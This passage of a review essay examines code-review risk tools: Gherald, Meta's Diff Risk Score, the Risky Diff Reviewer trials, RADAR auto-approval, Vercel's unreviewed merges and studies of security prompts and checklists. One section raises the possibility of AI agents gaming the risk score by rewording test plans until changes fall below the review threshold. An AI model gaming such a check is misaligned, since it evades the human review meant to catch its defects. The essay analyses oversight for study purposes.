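Nearly all of the evidence comes from the easier defects. Three of the five defective changes involved hexadecimal and octal numbers, and none of the 20 graduate students in a pilot study found the defects in them. In the main experiment, 16 reviewers got one of these harder changes alongside an easier defective one. Only four found any known defect, three of the nine with Gherald and one of the seven without it. The averages imply that at least one reviewer in each group found a hard defect, but the numbers are too small to compare the groups. Knowing that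 a method has often been buggy doesn't help much if a reviewer doesn't know which prefixes Java accepts for a hexadecimal number.

Across all 48 participants, the correlation between risk awareness and effectiveness was only 0.07, so those who ranked the changes well were hardly any better at finding defects. The data therefore don't support the idea that people found more defects because they had a better idea of where the risk was.

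The design may explain why, since everyone had to review all three changes and the ranking didn't affect which ones got read. Alice, with three reviews waiting and her own work to do, might gain much more from a good ranking, because it would stop her skimming Bob's patch. A team could also use a score to decide who reads a change, as Meta did when it tested extra reviewers for high-risk changes. The history on the screen may have made participants read more closely, but nobody measured that.

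All the participants were outsiders to the project, and Yu and colleagues suggest reading the results as the experience of newcomers. A maintainer who has repeatedly fixed the same file would already know it is risky without seeing a score.

### Scores for changes that agents write

The Apache data ended in July 2022, before coding agents were submitting many changes, and the experiment used only small changes. *What to Cut Predicting Unnecessary Methods in Agentic Code Generation* (2026) notes that agents put substantially more code into each pull request. This makes the averaging problem worse, because a large change has more harmless files to dilute the risk from the dangerous one.

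The author score transfers worst. If the author is recorded as the agent's account, a busy agent soon has more past changes than anyone else and looks like the project's most experienced developer, even if the company behind it replaced the model last week. The agent's changes also lower the human developers' scores, because experience is scored relative to the highest value. A maintainer with 200 past changes who used to score 1.0 for project experience would drop to 0.1 once an agent had submitted 2,000.

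The alternative is to count the submitter of a change as its author, but a long record of submitted changes shows familiarity with the code only if the submitter wrote or at least read them. The project may not know who wrote each change. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, inspected 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, an agent and a human had both contributed in 22%, and a human had done all the work in 6%. The rest were unclear.

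Losing the author score may not matter much to a model that predicts risk. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Prime Video, describes earlier research in which the size and complexity of a change were the strongest predictors and developer experience only complemented them. Gherald would lose a larger part of the information it gives reviewers, because it leaves out size, which they can see for themselves.

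File history probably transfers better. In *Will It Survive?*, a file's size and recent changes were better than the words in the code at predicting whether someone would later modify an agent's code. They scored 0.78 and the words scored 0.70, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But only about 36% of the modifications to agent code were bug fixes.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) comes closer to predicting defects because it compares merged agent changes that later needed a verified fix with those that didn't. Across all projects, the two groups looked nearly identical when merged. Within a single project, however, a change with ten times as many commits (saved steps of work) had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Gherald doesn't use commit count, which would be easy to add.

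The type of task may matter too. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) examined 7,191 agent pull requests in Python projects for breaking changes, which are edits that stop other code from working with the program. The agents' overall rate was 3.45%, lower than the rate for humans, but it rose to 6.72% when agents restructured existing code and 9.35% when they did routine chores. A busy reviewer might approve a chore without checking it closely.

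If agents do introduce fewer defects than people, a larger share of risk flags will be wrong. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to their origins and found slightly fewer in agent pull requests than in human ones. Suppose a predictor catches 17% of defective changes and wrongly flags 3% of sound ones, as JITLine did for Qt. If 15% of changes are defective, half of its flags are right. If only 7.5% are defective, about 31% of the same predictor's flags are right. It's too early to rely on the lower defect rate, though, because agents may get easier tasks and people have had less time to find the bugs in recent code.

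Most other predictors for agent changes forecast something else, such as acceptance or review effort. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a project would accept a change from the information available at submission, but they were much less successful at predicting the number of comments or the time to merge. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports better results for effort. Its model uses simple cues such as file types and patch size, and when maintainers can inspect only 20% of agent changes, it identifies 69% of those that will take the most work.

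That could save maintainers a lot of time, but effort is a poor measure of risk. The study suggests fast-tracking simple fixes, and the faulty login edit looks like one because it is short and its tests pass.

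## Extra reviewers for high-risk changes: a randomized trial at Meta

Meta went further than Gherald by using a risk score to decide who reads a change. When a change scored in the top 5%, software added another reviewer. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of this approach, covering about 21,000 changes in total. In the first, the added reviewer and a prompt before merging led to more comments and more abandoned changes, with almost no delay. Neither trial counted the defects or incidents that got through.

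### How the Diff Risk Score works

The Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious incident, such as the failure of a product's core function or a major privacy or billing problem. Many defects never cause such an incident. If the faulty login edit left people signed in for months and nobody noticed, it would count as a safe change in the training data.

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to produce the score. Each training example contained a past change's title, its test plan (the commands the author ran to check it) and the edited code, followed by a marker and a label. The model learned to predict the label, which was "1" if the change had caused an incident and "0" if not.

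To score a new change, the software gives the language model everything except the label. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text, and the software computes the score from the probabilities of "0" and "1". A higher probability of "1" means a higher score. The researchers decided against asking the model for a number because its numbers might not be comparable across changes.

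The score is useful for ranking changes, but it isn't the probability of an incident, because the researchers resampled the training data to have five safe changes for every harmful one. Only 0.23% of the original changes had caused an incident. The labels are better than most because Meta investigates each incident and records the change that triggered it, whereas SZZ can only infer the change from later bug fixes.

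The model takes the new code as input, so unlike Gherald, it could score the login edit differently with `and` than with `or`. The version that Abreu and colleagues tested also doesn't use the author's record, so an agent that submits many changes wouldn't be treated as the company's most experienced engineer.

They tested it on 181,052 later changes, of which 305 had caused incidents, and compared it with the statistical model that Meta was using at the time:

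| Share of changes flagged | Incident-causing changes caught, older model | Incident-causing changes caught, language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Flagging 5%, 10% or 50% of changes at random would catch the same percentage of the incident-causing ones. The language model also beat the existing model in a second part of the company, whose changes it had not trained on. With 5% of changes flagged there, it caught 21.9% of the incident-causing changes, compared with 11.9% for the existing model.

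At the 5% level, the model would flag about 9,050 changes and catch 80 of the 305 that caused incidents. About one flagged change in 113 caused an incident, compared with one in 594 overall, so over 99% of the warnings were false alarms. Yu and colleagues rejected JITLine over a much lower false-alarm rate. But incidents are far rarer than ordinary defects, and a false alarm does little harm if it only brings in another reviewer. The more serious limitation is that the model would miss the other 225 harmful changes.

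In Meta's earlier system, which was closer to the risk zones of the Agent Governance Manifest, experts listed the parts of the codebase they considered dangerous. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) checked those lists against past incidents in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*. The lists covered 27.3% of all changes and about 38% of the changes that caused incidents, not much better than chance. A simple model based on each file's record and properties caught 56% while flagging the same number of changes, and adding details of the change itself raised this to 60.8%. Experts' lists may still be the best option for a project with no incident records, but these results are a reason to check the lists against such records where they exist.

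### From the warning to the merge

Paraspatki and colleagues tested a workflow called Risky Diff Reviewer. When a change scores above the 95th percentile, the review page shows a warning and highlights the snippets of code that look riskiest. Abreu and colleagues measured accuracy only for whole changes, so it's unclear how often the highlights include the faulty line. Researchers could check this with records of outages that engineers can trace to particular changed lines, like those used in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), a study from an unnamed large technology company.

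The software then adds the top candidate from Meta's reviewer recommender. It names one person because team members may each leave a review to the others. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes how Meta, for the same reason, began assigning a named reviewer to changes assigned only to a team. If the chosen person is away or doesn't know the code, the author or a reviewer can pass the review to someone else and record why.

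The author usually clears the warning in one of two ways. They can get approval from the added reviewer or from another person high on the recommender's list. Or they can add a mitigation plan that makes the change easy to undo, for example by putting the new code behind a switch.

For the login edit, the first option gives someone a chance to spot the `and`. The second leaves the `and` in place but lets the team quickly restore the old 12-hour rule. That is a sensible way to limit an outage, which people notice soon, but it helps less when a session stays open too long without anyone noticing.

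If the author tries to merge without clearing the warning, a dialog prompts them for a reason, such as an urgent fix or an expert review that has already happened, and then lets them proceed. The software logs the bypass, and it opens an issue if the recommended reviewers haven't approved the change. Paraspatki and colleagues describe the bypass rate as low but don't give a figure.

### The first trial

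The first trial ran for five weeks and covered 15,794 changes from the top 5%, excluding configuration changes. It randomly assigned 7,813 of them to the new workflow and 7,981 to the standard one.

| Measure | Difference with the new workflow | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Changes abandoned | +13.09% | 0.01 |
| Final version below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% | Below 0.01 |
| Comments of at least 200 characters | +9% | Below 0.01 |
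| All comments | +6.18% | Below 0.01 |
| Number of people commenting | +5.63% | Below 0.01 |
| Versions of the change | +4.89% | Below 0.01 |
| Reviewers' years at the company | +2.21% | Below 0.01 |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | +0.97% | Below 0.01 |
| Processing time, from submission to merge | +0.45% | 0.02 |
| Rejections | Not significant | 0.44 |

These are relative differences, and Paraspatki and colleagues don't report the underlying rates. A 13.09% increase could mean that authors abandon 11.3% of such changes instead of 10%, or about 2.3% instead of 2%.

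The workflow changed people's behavior and took very little extra time. But some of the increases follow almost automatically from adding a person to the review, and the researchers expected them. The 2.21% increase in experience is also small, equal to about 40 days if reviewers had been at Meta for five years on average.

The most puzzling result is that reviewing time rose by only 0.97%. If reviewers normally spent an hour in total on a change, that would be 35 extra seconds, which is too short for a careful second reading. Perhaps the added reviewers mostly skimmed, or the original reviewers read less because someone else was now responsible. The figure may also be an average per reviewer, in which case the total would have risen more.

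Paraspatki and colleagues interpret the abandoned changes as a sign of caution. They suggest that reviewers' comments let authors decide for themselves to withdraw a change, so rejections didn't rise. Some authors may well have withdrawn defective code, but others may have given up on sound code or split it into smaller changes that each scored below the threshold. The trial counted every abandonment as a success, even though a reviewer who causes an author to abandon a good change has made the wrong merge decision. In the second trial, the researchers instead monitored abandonment as a possible side effect.

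The trial also provides little evidence about the effect of the warning itself. Control changes followed the standard workflow, and the paper's description of the review page suggests that the warning appears there too. If so, both groups had the warning, and the results measure the combined effect of the added reviewer and the dialog. A few passages instead describe flagging as part of the new workflow, in which case the trial tested all three together. Under either reading, the effect of the reviewer can't be separated from that of the dialog. The dialog might lead an author to revise a change to avoid having to justify it, before the added reviewer has opened it.

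### When the score is both trigger and outcome

Under the new workflow, 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. Paraspatki and colleagues argue that authors and reviewers acted to reduce the risk and that the lower score confirms it. But the same score triggered the workflow. Once a change falls below the threshold, the warning clears and, as Paraspatki and colleagues point out, the author no longer needs the extra reviewer. Authors therefore have a reason to lower the score whether or not the code becomes safer.

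An author could do this honestly, by fixing a bug or removing a dangerous part of the change. But the model also uses the title and test plan, so rewording them might lower the score without changing the code. Neither trial measured how often authors did this or how much rewording can change the score. The review page may have encouraged authors to focus on the score, since Abreu and colleagues say the page listed actions that would reduce it.

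Meta's researchers had already met a version of this problem in their older statistical model, whose risk score rose as more reviewers joined a change. Extra reviewers presumably don't cause incidents. Mockus and colleagues explain that engineers bring in more reviewers when they already suspect that a change is dangerous, and the model's score reflected this pattern. The score predicted incidents well but was a terrible guide to preventing them, because an author could lower it by removing reviewers. The team concluded that it couldn't deploy a model that seemed to encourage developers to cut reviews or tests, and chose other predictors.

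Two statistical effects could also lower the scores. All the changes in the trial had scored unusually high, some of them partly by chance, and a revised version of such a change will tend to score lower even if the revision is trivial. This affects both groups, but authors in the new workflow produced 4.89% more versions, so their scores had more chances to fall.

The other effect comes from abandoned changes, which are excluded because the researchers define the outcome by the version that authors merged. If the new workflow led authors to abandon more of the highest-scoring changes, a larger share of the rest would be below the threshold, even if nobody had improved any code. This probably explains only part of the result. It could account for a rise of at most about 1.5% if authors in the control group abandoned 10% of changes, and for all 9.56% only if they abandoned around 40%.

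So some authors probably made their changes safer, but the size of the improvement is unknown. A second model, trained separately and hidden from authors, could help measure it by scoring the merged versions, or engineers could judge a sample without knowing which workflow each change went through.

This will matter more as agents write more of the changes. An agent told to get below the threshold could try a hundred versions of a test plan in a few minutes, while a person might reword it once or twice. In a 2025 account of the score, Meta said that it wanted AI agents to generate changes that reduce risk automatically. It would be a mistake to judge those agents by the score they were trying to lower.

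### A better choice of reviewer

Engineers complained that the recommender often picked the wrong person. Its designers wanted faster reviews, so they had trained it to predict who would take any action on a change. A recommender trained this way would favor someone who approves everything within minutes.

Paraspatki and colleagues therefore trained a new recommender on a weighted score of each candidate's suitability. Experience with the relevant files counts for 25%. Another 55% depends on the candidate's relationship with the author, including time spent looking at the author's changes and how often the two have commented on or reviewed each other's work. The remaining 20% covers comments on relevant changes and how recent the contact was. A close colleague will understand the context but may also miss the same problems as the author. For the login edit, the best reviewer might be a security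 engineer who has never worked with the author.

The second trial compared the two recommenders for two weeks on 5,372 changes from the top 2.5%, all of which went through the Risky Diff Reviewer workflow. With the new recommender, the recommended reviewer made 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more changes. Reviewing time rose by 10.79%, much more than in the first trial. The evidence for this increase is weaker, though (p = 0.04, with 12 measures tested).

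There was no significant change in total comments, long comments, rejections, abandoned changes or final risk scores. The new recommender seems to have found people who were more willing to take part, but these results don't show whether they were better at finding problems. An acceptance clears the warning, so more acceptances could mean that better-informed reviewers were satisfied, or that friendly colleagues approved changes too easily. Meta has since adopted the new recommender for the top 5% of changes.

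### Incidents after merging

Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that comments, reviewing time and the other measures don't directly show whether the workflow prevents defects or incidents, and that the final risk score is only a model's output. They leave longer-term outcomes to future work. They also note that the trials were short, covered only the riskiest changes at one company, and excluded some groups. The same people could review changes in both arms of a trial, so habits from one arm may have carried over to the other.

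Even counting incidents might not have shown whether the workflow prevented them. If one in 113 of these changes caused an incident, as in the earlier test of the score, each group in the first trial would have had about 70 incidents. The workflow would have had to prevent roughly 30% of them for the difference to be statistically significant. A six-month trial at the same rate could detect a reduction of about 14%, which seems a more realistic effect for one extra reviewer.

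Meta does have incident figures for another use of risk scores, choosing which changes to hold back during busy periods such as the winter holidays. It used to stop most merging in those periods. In the winter of 2023, it held back only the riskiest 16% of changes, and authors could still merge some of those by giving a reason. Mockus and colleagues report that engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous year's holiday freeze, while incidents fell by 52%.

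That is an impressive result, but it compares two different years, and other things may have changed between them. Some incidents may only have been postponed until engineers merged the changes they had held back. The policy worked by delaying risky changes, so the result doesn't show that an extra reviewer would have found the problems in them. Meta now also uses the score as one of several checks that let low-risk changes skip human review.

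## Letting low-risk changes skip human review: Meta's RADAR

Meta (2022) said that every change needed a review, "without exception". It has since built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), software that can approve and merge a change that no person has read. Risky Diff Reviewer adds a human reviewer to the changes with the highest Diff Risk Scores, and RADAR uses the same score to find changes that may not need one.

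Meta lets low-risk changes skip human review because of the amount of code its developers produce. In a year, the significant lines of code per human-merged change rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, the amount of code per developer roughly tripled. Meta attributes over 80% of the growth in changes to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has fallen.

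By the time of Meta's evaluation in 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted (undone) at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to fail, so these figures don't show that it reviews code as well as a person would.

### From submission to merge

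RADAR first sorts changes by who or what produced them. The lightest rules apply to fixed scripts that make the same edit in many files. People approve the script once, and its changes then need neither a risk score nor an AI review. AI-written changes go through more checks.

Suppose an agent deletes an old export function that no other code uses. It is following a runbook, a set of predefined instructions for one kind of cleanup. At each step, RADAR can hand the change back to a person:

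| Step | What sends the change to a person |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | The runbook lacks a good safety record over the past 60 days, is on a list of excluded runbooks, or has reached its daily limit |
| Static checks | The change touches open-source code or code subject to financial-reporting law, or it requires additional reviewers |
| Risk score | The score is above the lowest 50% for a trusted runbook, or above the lowest 20% for other AI sources |
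| AI review | A language model finds any sign of risk, or its confidence is below 8 out of 10 |
| Deterministic validation | A conventional automated check fails |
| Merge | A person rejects the change during a waiting period |

The AI reviewer looks for safe patterns, such as removing unused code, and for business logic that needs human judgment. Deleting the export function would probably pass.

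Each organization within Meta can set its own thresholds. One has loosened the risk threshold for bots so far that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer alone. Meta doesn't report what share of defects that reviewer catches. For comparison, Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes GitHub's own test of AI reviewers on 219 open-source changes. At $3 per review, the best setup with one model caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and two models together caught 66.2%. RADAR's reviewer has an easier job because it can pass anything doubtful to a person. Even so, a reviewer that missed a third of critical bugs would be a weak final check.

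Changes submitted by people face a stricter default threshold, and only the 5% with the lowest risk scores qualify. If an engineer submitted the agent's faulty login edit (`and` in place of `or`) under their own name, RADAR would probably treat it as human-written. For the edit to skip human review, the engineer would have to be on an on-call rotation and have either an eligible job or a recent record of changes. The automated tests would have to be in an acceptable state, and the edit could not involve any blocked files or phrases. It would then need a low enough risk score and the AI reviewer's approval.

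An edit that passed all these checks would be "verified". The engineer could then merge it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR would apply stricter criteria to decide whether to waive that later review. The engineer could still choose to wait for a human review.

The login edit should fail because it changes when people get signed out. But if nobody had put the login file on the blocklist, the outcome would depend on the risk score and how a language model interprets one condition.

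The checks on authors also limit who can use such a system. The PyTorch project (2026), which develops a machine-learning library that began at Meta, planned an open-source version of RADAR and noted that the original is "predicated on trust of the author". It therefore decided to restrict automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question. That version, GreenLight, is now in use, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Other companies have built their own systems. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of the software company's changes are approved without a human reviewer.

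### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold lets more changes skip review, but the added changes are riskier than the ones that already qualified. In Abreu and colleagues' test of the Diff Risk Score, the lowest-scoring 50% of changes contained 11.5% of those that caused incidents, while the lowest-scoring 90% contained 57.7%. On those figures, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% would let through 1.8 times as many changes but about five times as many that cause incidents, if no other check stopped them.

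After Meta moved RADAR's threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and 26.31% of changes passed verification. These percentages must cover different sets of changes, because a human-written change has to pass verification before RADAR can approve it. Neither is a percentage of all changes at Meta.

Meta presents this as a comparison over time but gives no approval rate for the period before the move, so the gain in yield is unknown. It also concludes that safety remained stable, but its evidence is the same two figures, one third and one fiftieth, which it calculated across all 535,290 changes rather than separately for each period.

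Judging the move would require the failure rate of the changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which the new threshold admits. These could fail several times as often as the rest while the overall failure rate still looked low. Meta also acknowledges that the AI models, validation rules or participating teams may have changed at the same time as the threshold.

A percentile limit also ranks changes only against each other. If Meta recalculates it as agents write more of the code, half of all changes will still fall below the 50th percentile, even if the typical change has become riskier.

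### Why low-risk changes fail less often

In an invented example, a company has 10,000 changes, 5,000 routine and 5,000 risky. Software reviews 3,000 of the routine ones, and people review everything else.

| Changes (invented) | Number | Reverted | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, reviewed by software | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| Routine, reviewed by people | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Risky, reviewed by people | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
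| All reviewed by people | 7,000 | 210 | 3% |

The software's revert rate is one third of the rate for human-reviewed changes, the same ratio that Meta reports. The software's rate is lower only because people reviewed all the risky changes. On routine changes, its revert rate is twice that of people. If people had reviewed its 3,000 changes as well as they reviewed other routine changes, 15 would have been reverted instead of 30.

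This effect is large in Meta's older data. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, the lower-scoring half of changes caused incidents at about one eighth the rate of the upper half. People had presumably reviewed both halves, since Meta required review at the time. Sorting by risk score alone can therefore produce a large difference in incident rates without any automatic review. RADAR's ratio of one fiftieth is more extreme, but RADAR also filters by source, file and type of edit. It is impossible to tell how much of the remaining difference comes from better reviewing.

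The ratios are also hard to interpret because Meta calculates them for all the changes RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it didn't merge. Some of these went to human reviewers, and others may never have merged and so couldn't have failed. If none of them merged, the revert rate among merged changes would be about 54% of the rate elsewhere, not 33%, assuming the comparison group contained only merged changes.

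Meta had experts examine the production incidents. Its wording is ambiguous, but they seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Mistakes usually look easier to spot in hindsight, so this conclusion counts in RADAR's favor. But the experts may have had few incidents to examine. If other changes caused incidents at the rate in the earlier test, one in 594, RADAR's changes would have caused about 18. Meta reports no similar check of the reverted changes, or of defects that nobody had noticed yet.

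### What a fair comparison would need

The simplest fair test would take changes that RADAR is ready to approve and randomly send some of them to human reviewers. Both groups would then contain the same mix of changes, so a difference in reverts would reflect how they were reviewed. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in reverts from 0.5% to 1%, Meta would need about 4,700 changes in each group. RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day, so finding enough changes would be easy, though people would have to review half of the sample.

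Incidents are probably too rare for this test to measure, so Meta could have engineers audit a random sample of approved changes and count the defects that RADAR missed. The sample should include some planted defects, because the auditors might find nothing only because they skimmed.

Meta's evaluation contains no random assignment and reports no random audit. Meta says its results aren't causal estimates and that the changes RADAR handles may differ from others in unmeasured ways. Colleagues review some verified changes after the merge, so Meta may already have data on what RADAR let through, at least among changes that didn't qualify for a full waiver. It doesn't report what those reviews found.

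Vercel, a web-hosting company, provides a closer comparison in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. A language model labels each change as low or high risk. Low-risk changes can merge without a reviewer, although engineers may still ask for one. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed.

Comparing low-risk changes with each other removes much of the selection effect, but not all of it, because engineers probably asked for reviews when they felt less sure of their code. There were also only two reverts. If review made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of both being in the reviewed group. Vercel puts the upper limit for the true revert rate of unreviewed changes at 0.6%, which is higher than the 0.39% it observed with review. The data therefore rule out a large loss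 of quality but not a modest one.

### Where the saved attention goes

Even if automatic review is slightly worse on routine changes, the policy could reduce harm overall. Reviewers have limited time, and skipping deleted functions and reworded help pages would let them spend more of it on the login code. Catching one serious security hole might justify a few extra defects in routine changes.

RADAR seems to save time. Meta reports that the median time from publishing a change to closing it was "over 330%" lower than for human-reviewed changes, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. DX's *What are code reviews even for*, a software development newsletter article, interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or a reduction of roughly 70%. If Meta meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction would be about 77%. The median time spent waiting for and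 undergoing review was 35% lower.

Meta says these figures come from a "difference-in-differences style" comparison, which measures how much two groups changed over the same period so that trends affecting both cancel out. But Meta doesn't give the full model, and it presents the results as a plain gap between RADAR's changes and human-reviewed ones. Simple changes tend to close faster whoever reviews them, which would exaggerate the gain. Still, removing the wait for a person very likely saves some time.

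Meta didn't measure whether reviewers spent the saved time on riskier changes, or whether they found more defects in them. It infers from the shorter waits that attention shifts to those changes. Reviewing time barely rose in the trial of extra reviewers, which gives some reason to doubt that inference.

After Vercel's policy began, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 to 9.0 hours. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and Vercel's agent had also begun posting warnings on high-risk changes, which may have prompted some of those concerns. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with little scrutiny fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%.

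Counting skipped reviews may also overstate how much reviewer attention is saved. Before the policy, people at Vercel approved over half of all changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Skipping a five-minute approval mostly saves the author's waiting time. It also means no second engineer sees the code. Meta warns that this loss of shared knowledge could become a bigger problem as RADAR covers more changes, but for now considers the trade-off worthwhile because RADAR's changes differ from the ones people typically review.

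During Vercel's experiment, a change to how the site redirects visitors caused an incident and was rolled back. The classifier had labeled it high risk and sent it to a person, who approved it.

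## Directing attention: security instructions, checklists and file order

Vercel's incident shows that sending a dangerous change to a person helps only if that person finds what is wrong with it. In five experiments published between 2019 and 2022, researchers tried to help reviewers by telling them what kind of problem to look for, giving them checklists, or changing the order of the code.

People wrote most of the code in these experiments. AI-written code may contain a different mix of mistakes, but newer AI models haven't changed how people read, so the results still matter.

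### What reviewers miss without a prompt

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The instructions didn't mention security, but the code each person reviewed contained one security flaw.

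In one version, the program put a user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could alter the command through what they typed. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in many textbooks. In the other version, the program accepted a negative amount, which a user could exploit.

After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what or where it was. Those who had missed it could look again.

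| Flaw | Found without a warning | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of the other 28 | 15 |
| Unchecked amount | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of the other 52 | 45 |

Both flaws come from failing to check a user's input. Braz and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since reviewers can recognize SQL injection from a standard pattern but have to work out how someone might abuse a negative number. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking and brain-imaging study in which developers often relied on familiar patterns when assessing unfamiliar code.

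The warning seems to have helped, but everyone who reviewed the code a second time had been warned, and some of them would probably have found the flaw just by rereading the code.

### Asking for a security review

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 participants different instructions before a single review. The participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a web service.

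The code had two flaws. When a database command failed, the program wrote the command, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, to a log file. The program also hashed passwords (scrambled them for storage) with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

One group of reviewers got no special instructions. The researchers told the others that they were interested in security issues and defined the term "vulnerability" for them. Some of these reviewers also got a checklist.

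| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The instruction tripled the share of reviewers who found at least one vulnerability: 84 of the 117 reviewers with it did so (72%), compared with 8 of the 33 without it (24%). That is a very large effect for such a simple instruction. Braz and colleagues report that it made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

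The effect may be smaller in real reviews. Participants could guess that a researcher who mentions security has planted a vulnerability, whereas most changes in a real queue contain none. A reviewer who reads the same instruction every day may also stop paying attention to it. As in the Gherald experiment, the detection rates do not account for false reports.

It's unclear whether a risk label would have the same effect. The word "critical" gives reviewers a reason to be careful, but "focus on security" also gives them something to look for. When reviewing the faulty login edit, someone thinking about security might ask how long an abandoned session stays open, which would lead them to the `and`. A reviewer who sees only "critical" might recheck the variable names instead. A project that already labels its login code could easily add the more specific instruction.

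### What it takes to catch one flaw

The logged password shows why the instruction worked for some people and not others. A simplified version of the flaw might look like this:

```python
query = build_registration_command(email, password)
try:
    database.run(query)
except DatabaseError:
    log.error("Registration failed: " + query)
```

To catch it, a reviewer has to do three things:

1. **Know** that a log shouldn't contain passwords. People who can't open the user database may be able to read the log.
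2. **Notice** the last line. It runs only when something fails, and recording errors is normally good practice. One participant who missed the flaw said they hadn't focused on the error handling.
3. **Hold in mind** that `query` contains the password and that nothing has scrambled it yet. The last line doesn't mention a password, so the reviewer has to remember the first line or go back to it.

An instruction to focus on security mainly helps reviewers notice possible problems. It makes them more likely to stop at the last line and ask what the program is logging. They still need to understand logs and keep track of what `query` contains.

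The reasons participants gave for missing the flaws fit this account. Among those who did not get the security instruction, the most common reason for missing the logged password was a focus on something other than security (nine mentions). Six people said they had overlooked the code, and four said they lacked the knowledge. For MD5, the most common reason was a lack of knowledge or experience (ten mentions). This was also the main reason among people who had the instruction and still missed MD5. Participants gave these explanations after seeing the answer, so they are only a rough guide.

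A distracted reviewer who knows MD5 is unsafe may need only a reminder, but one who thinks it is safe can look straight at it and approve it. In that case the team needs a different reviewer, some training or an automated check, such as a search for the name "MD5", which would have caught this flaw every time.

A general warning doesn't fully solve the attention problem either. In the 2021 experiment, those who never found the unchecked amount knew that the code contained a vulnerability, but not which line to examine. Many of them blamed a lack of attention or a focus on other parts of the code.

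### Defects that span several places

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) provides evidence that memory is a separate limit. In the study, 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. The changes contained 22 known defects in total.

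Afterwards, 45 participants took a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They had to remember letters while solving arithmetic problems.

Six of the defects were "delocalized", meaning that a reviewer needs to combine information from several parts of the code to find them. In the small change, for example, one method expected a column's old position followed by its new one, but the calling code supplied them in the opposite order. The same change had faulty boundary checks, which a reviewer could spot by reading a single method.

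People with more working memory tended to find more of the delocalized defects. The association was moderate, and it almost disappeared for the other defects. Baum and colleagues conclude that reviewers with average working memory can still do valuable work. However, the experiment didn't vary anyone's memory, so other differences between people could explain part of the association.

Participants also found a larger share of the defects in the small change, which supports the common advice to keep changes small. However, everyone reviewed the small change first, so fatigue may have affected the later reviews.

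Baum and colleagues also tried placing related pieces of code next to each other, which should leave reviewers with less to remember. They tended to find defects more efficiently this way, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the experiment had fewer participants than planned.

### Why checklists add little

A checklist could in principle help with all three steps: it can remind reviewers of a problem they have forgotten, direct them to the right code, and help them keep track of what they have already checked.

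In *Less is More*, however, neither checklist significantly improved on an instruction to focus on security. The researchers had cut a standard 78-item security checklist to 22 items for one group and to the seven relevant to the code for another. Both versions covered the two flaws, and the review tool warned participants about any unanswered items.

The groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit from the seven-item list. Reviewers with the list found the MD5 flaw 7 percentage points more often than those with the instruction alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 points worse to 28 points better. The two groups had identical results for the logged password.

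Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 considered it helpful. One remembered the problem with MD5 only after seeing the relevant item. Another thought MD5 was a good choice and still did after using the list. A few ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.
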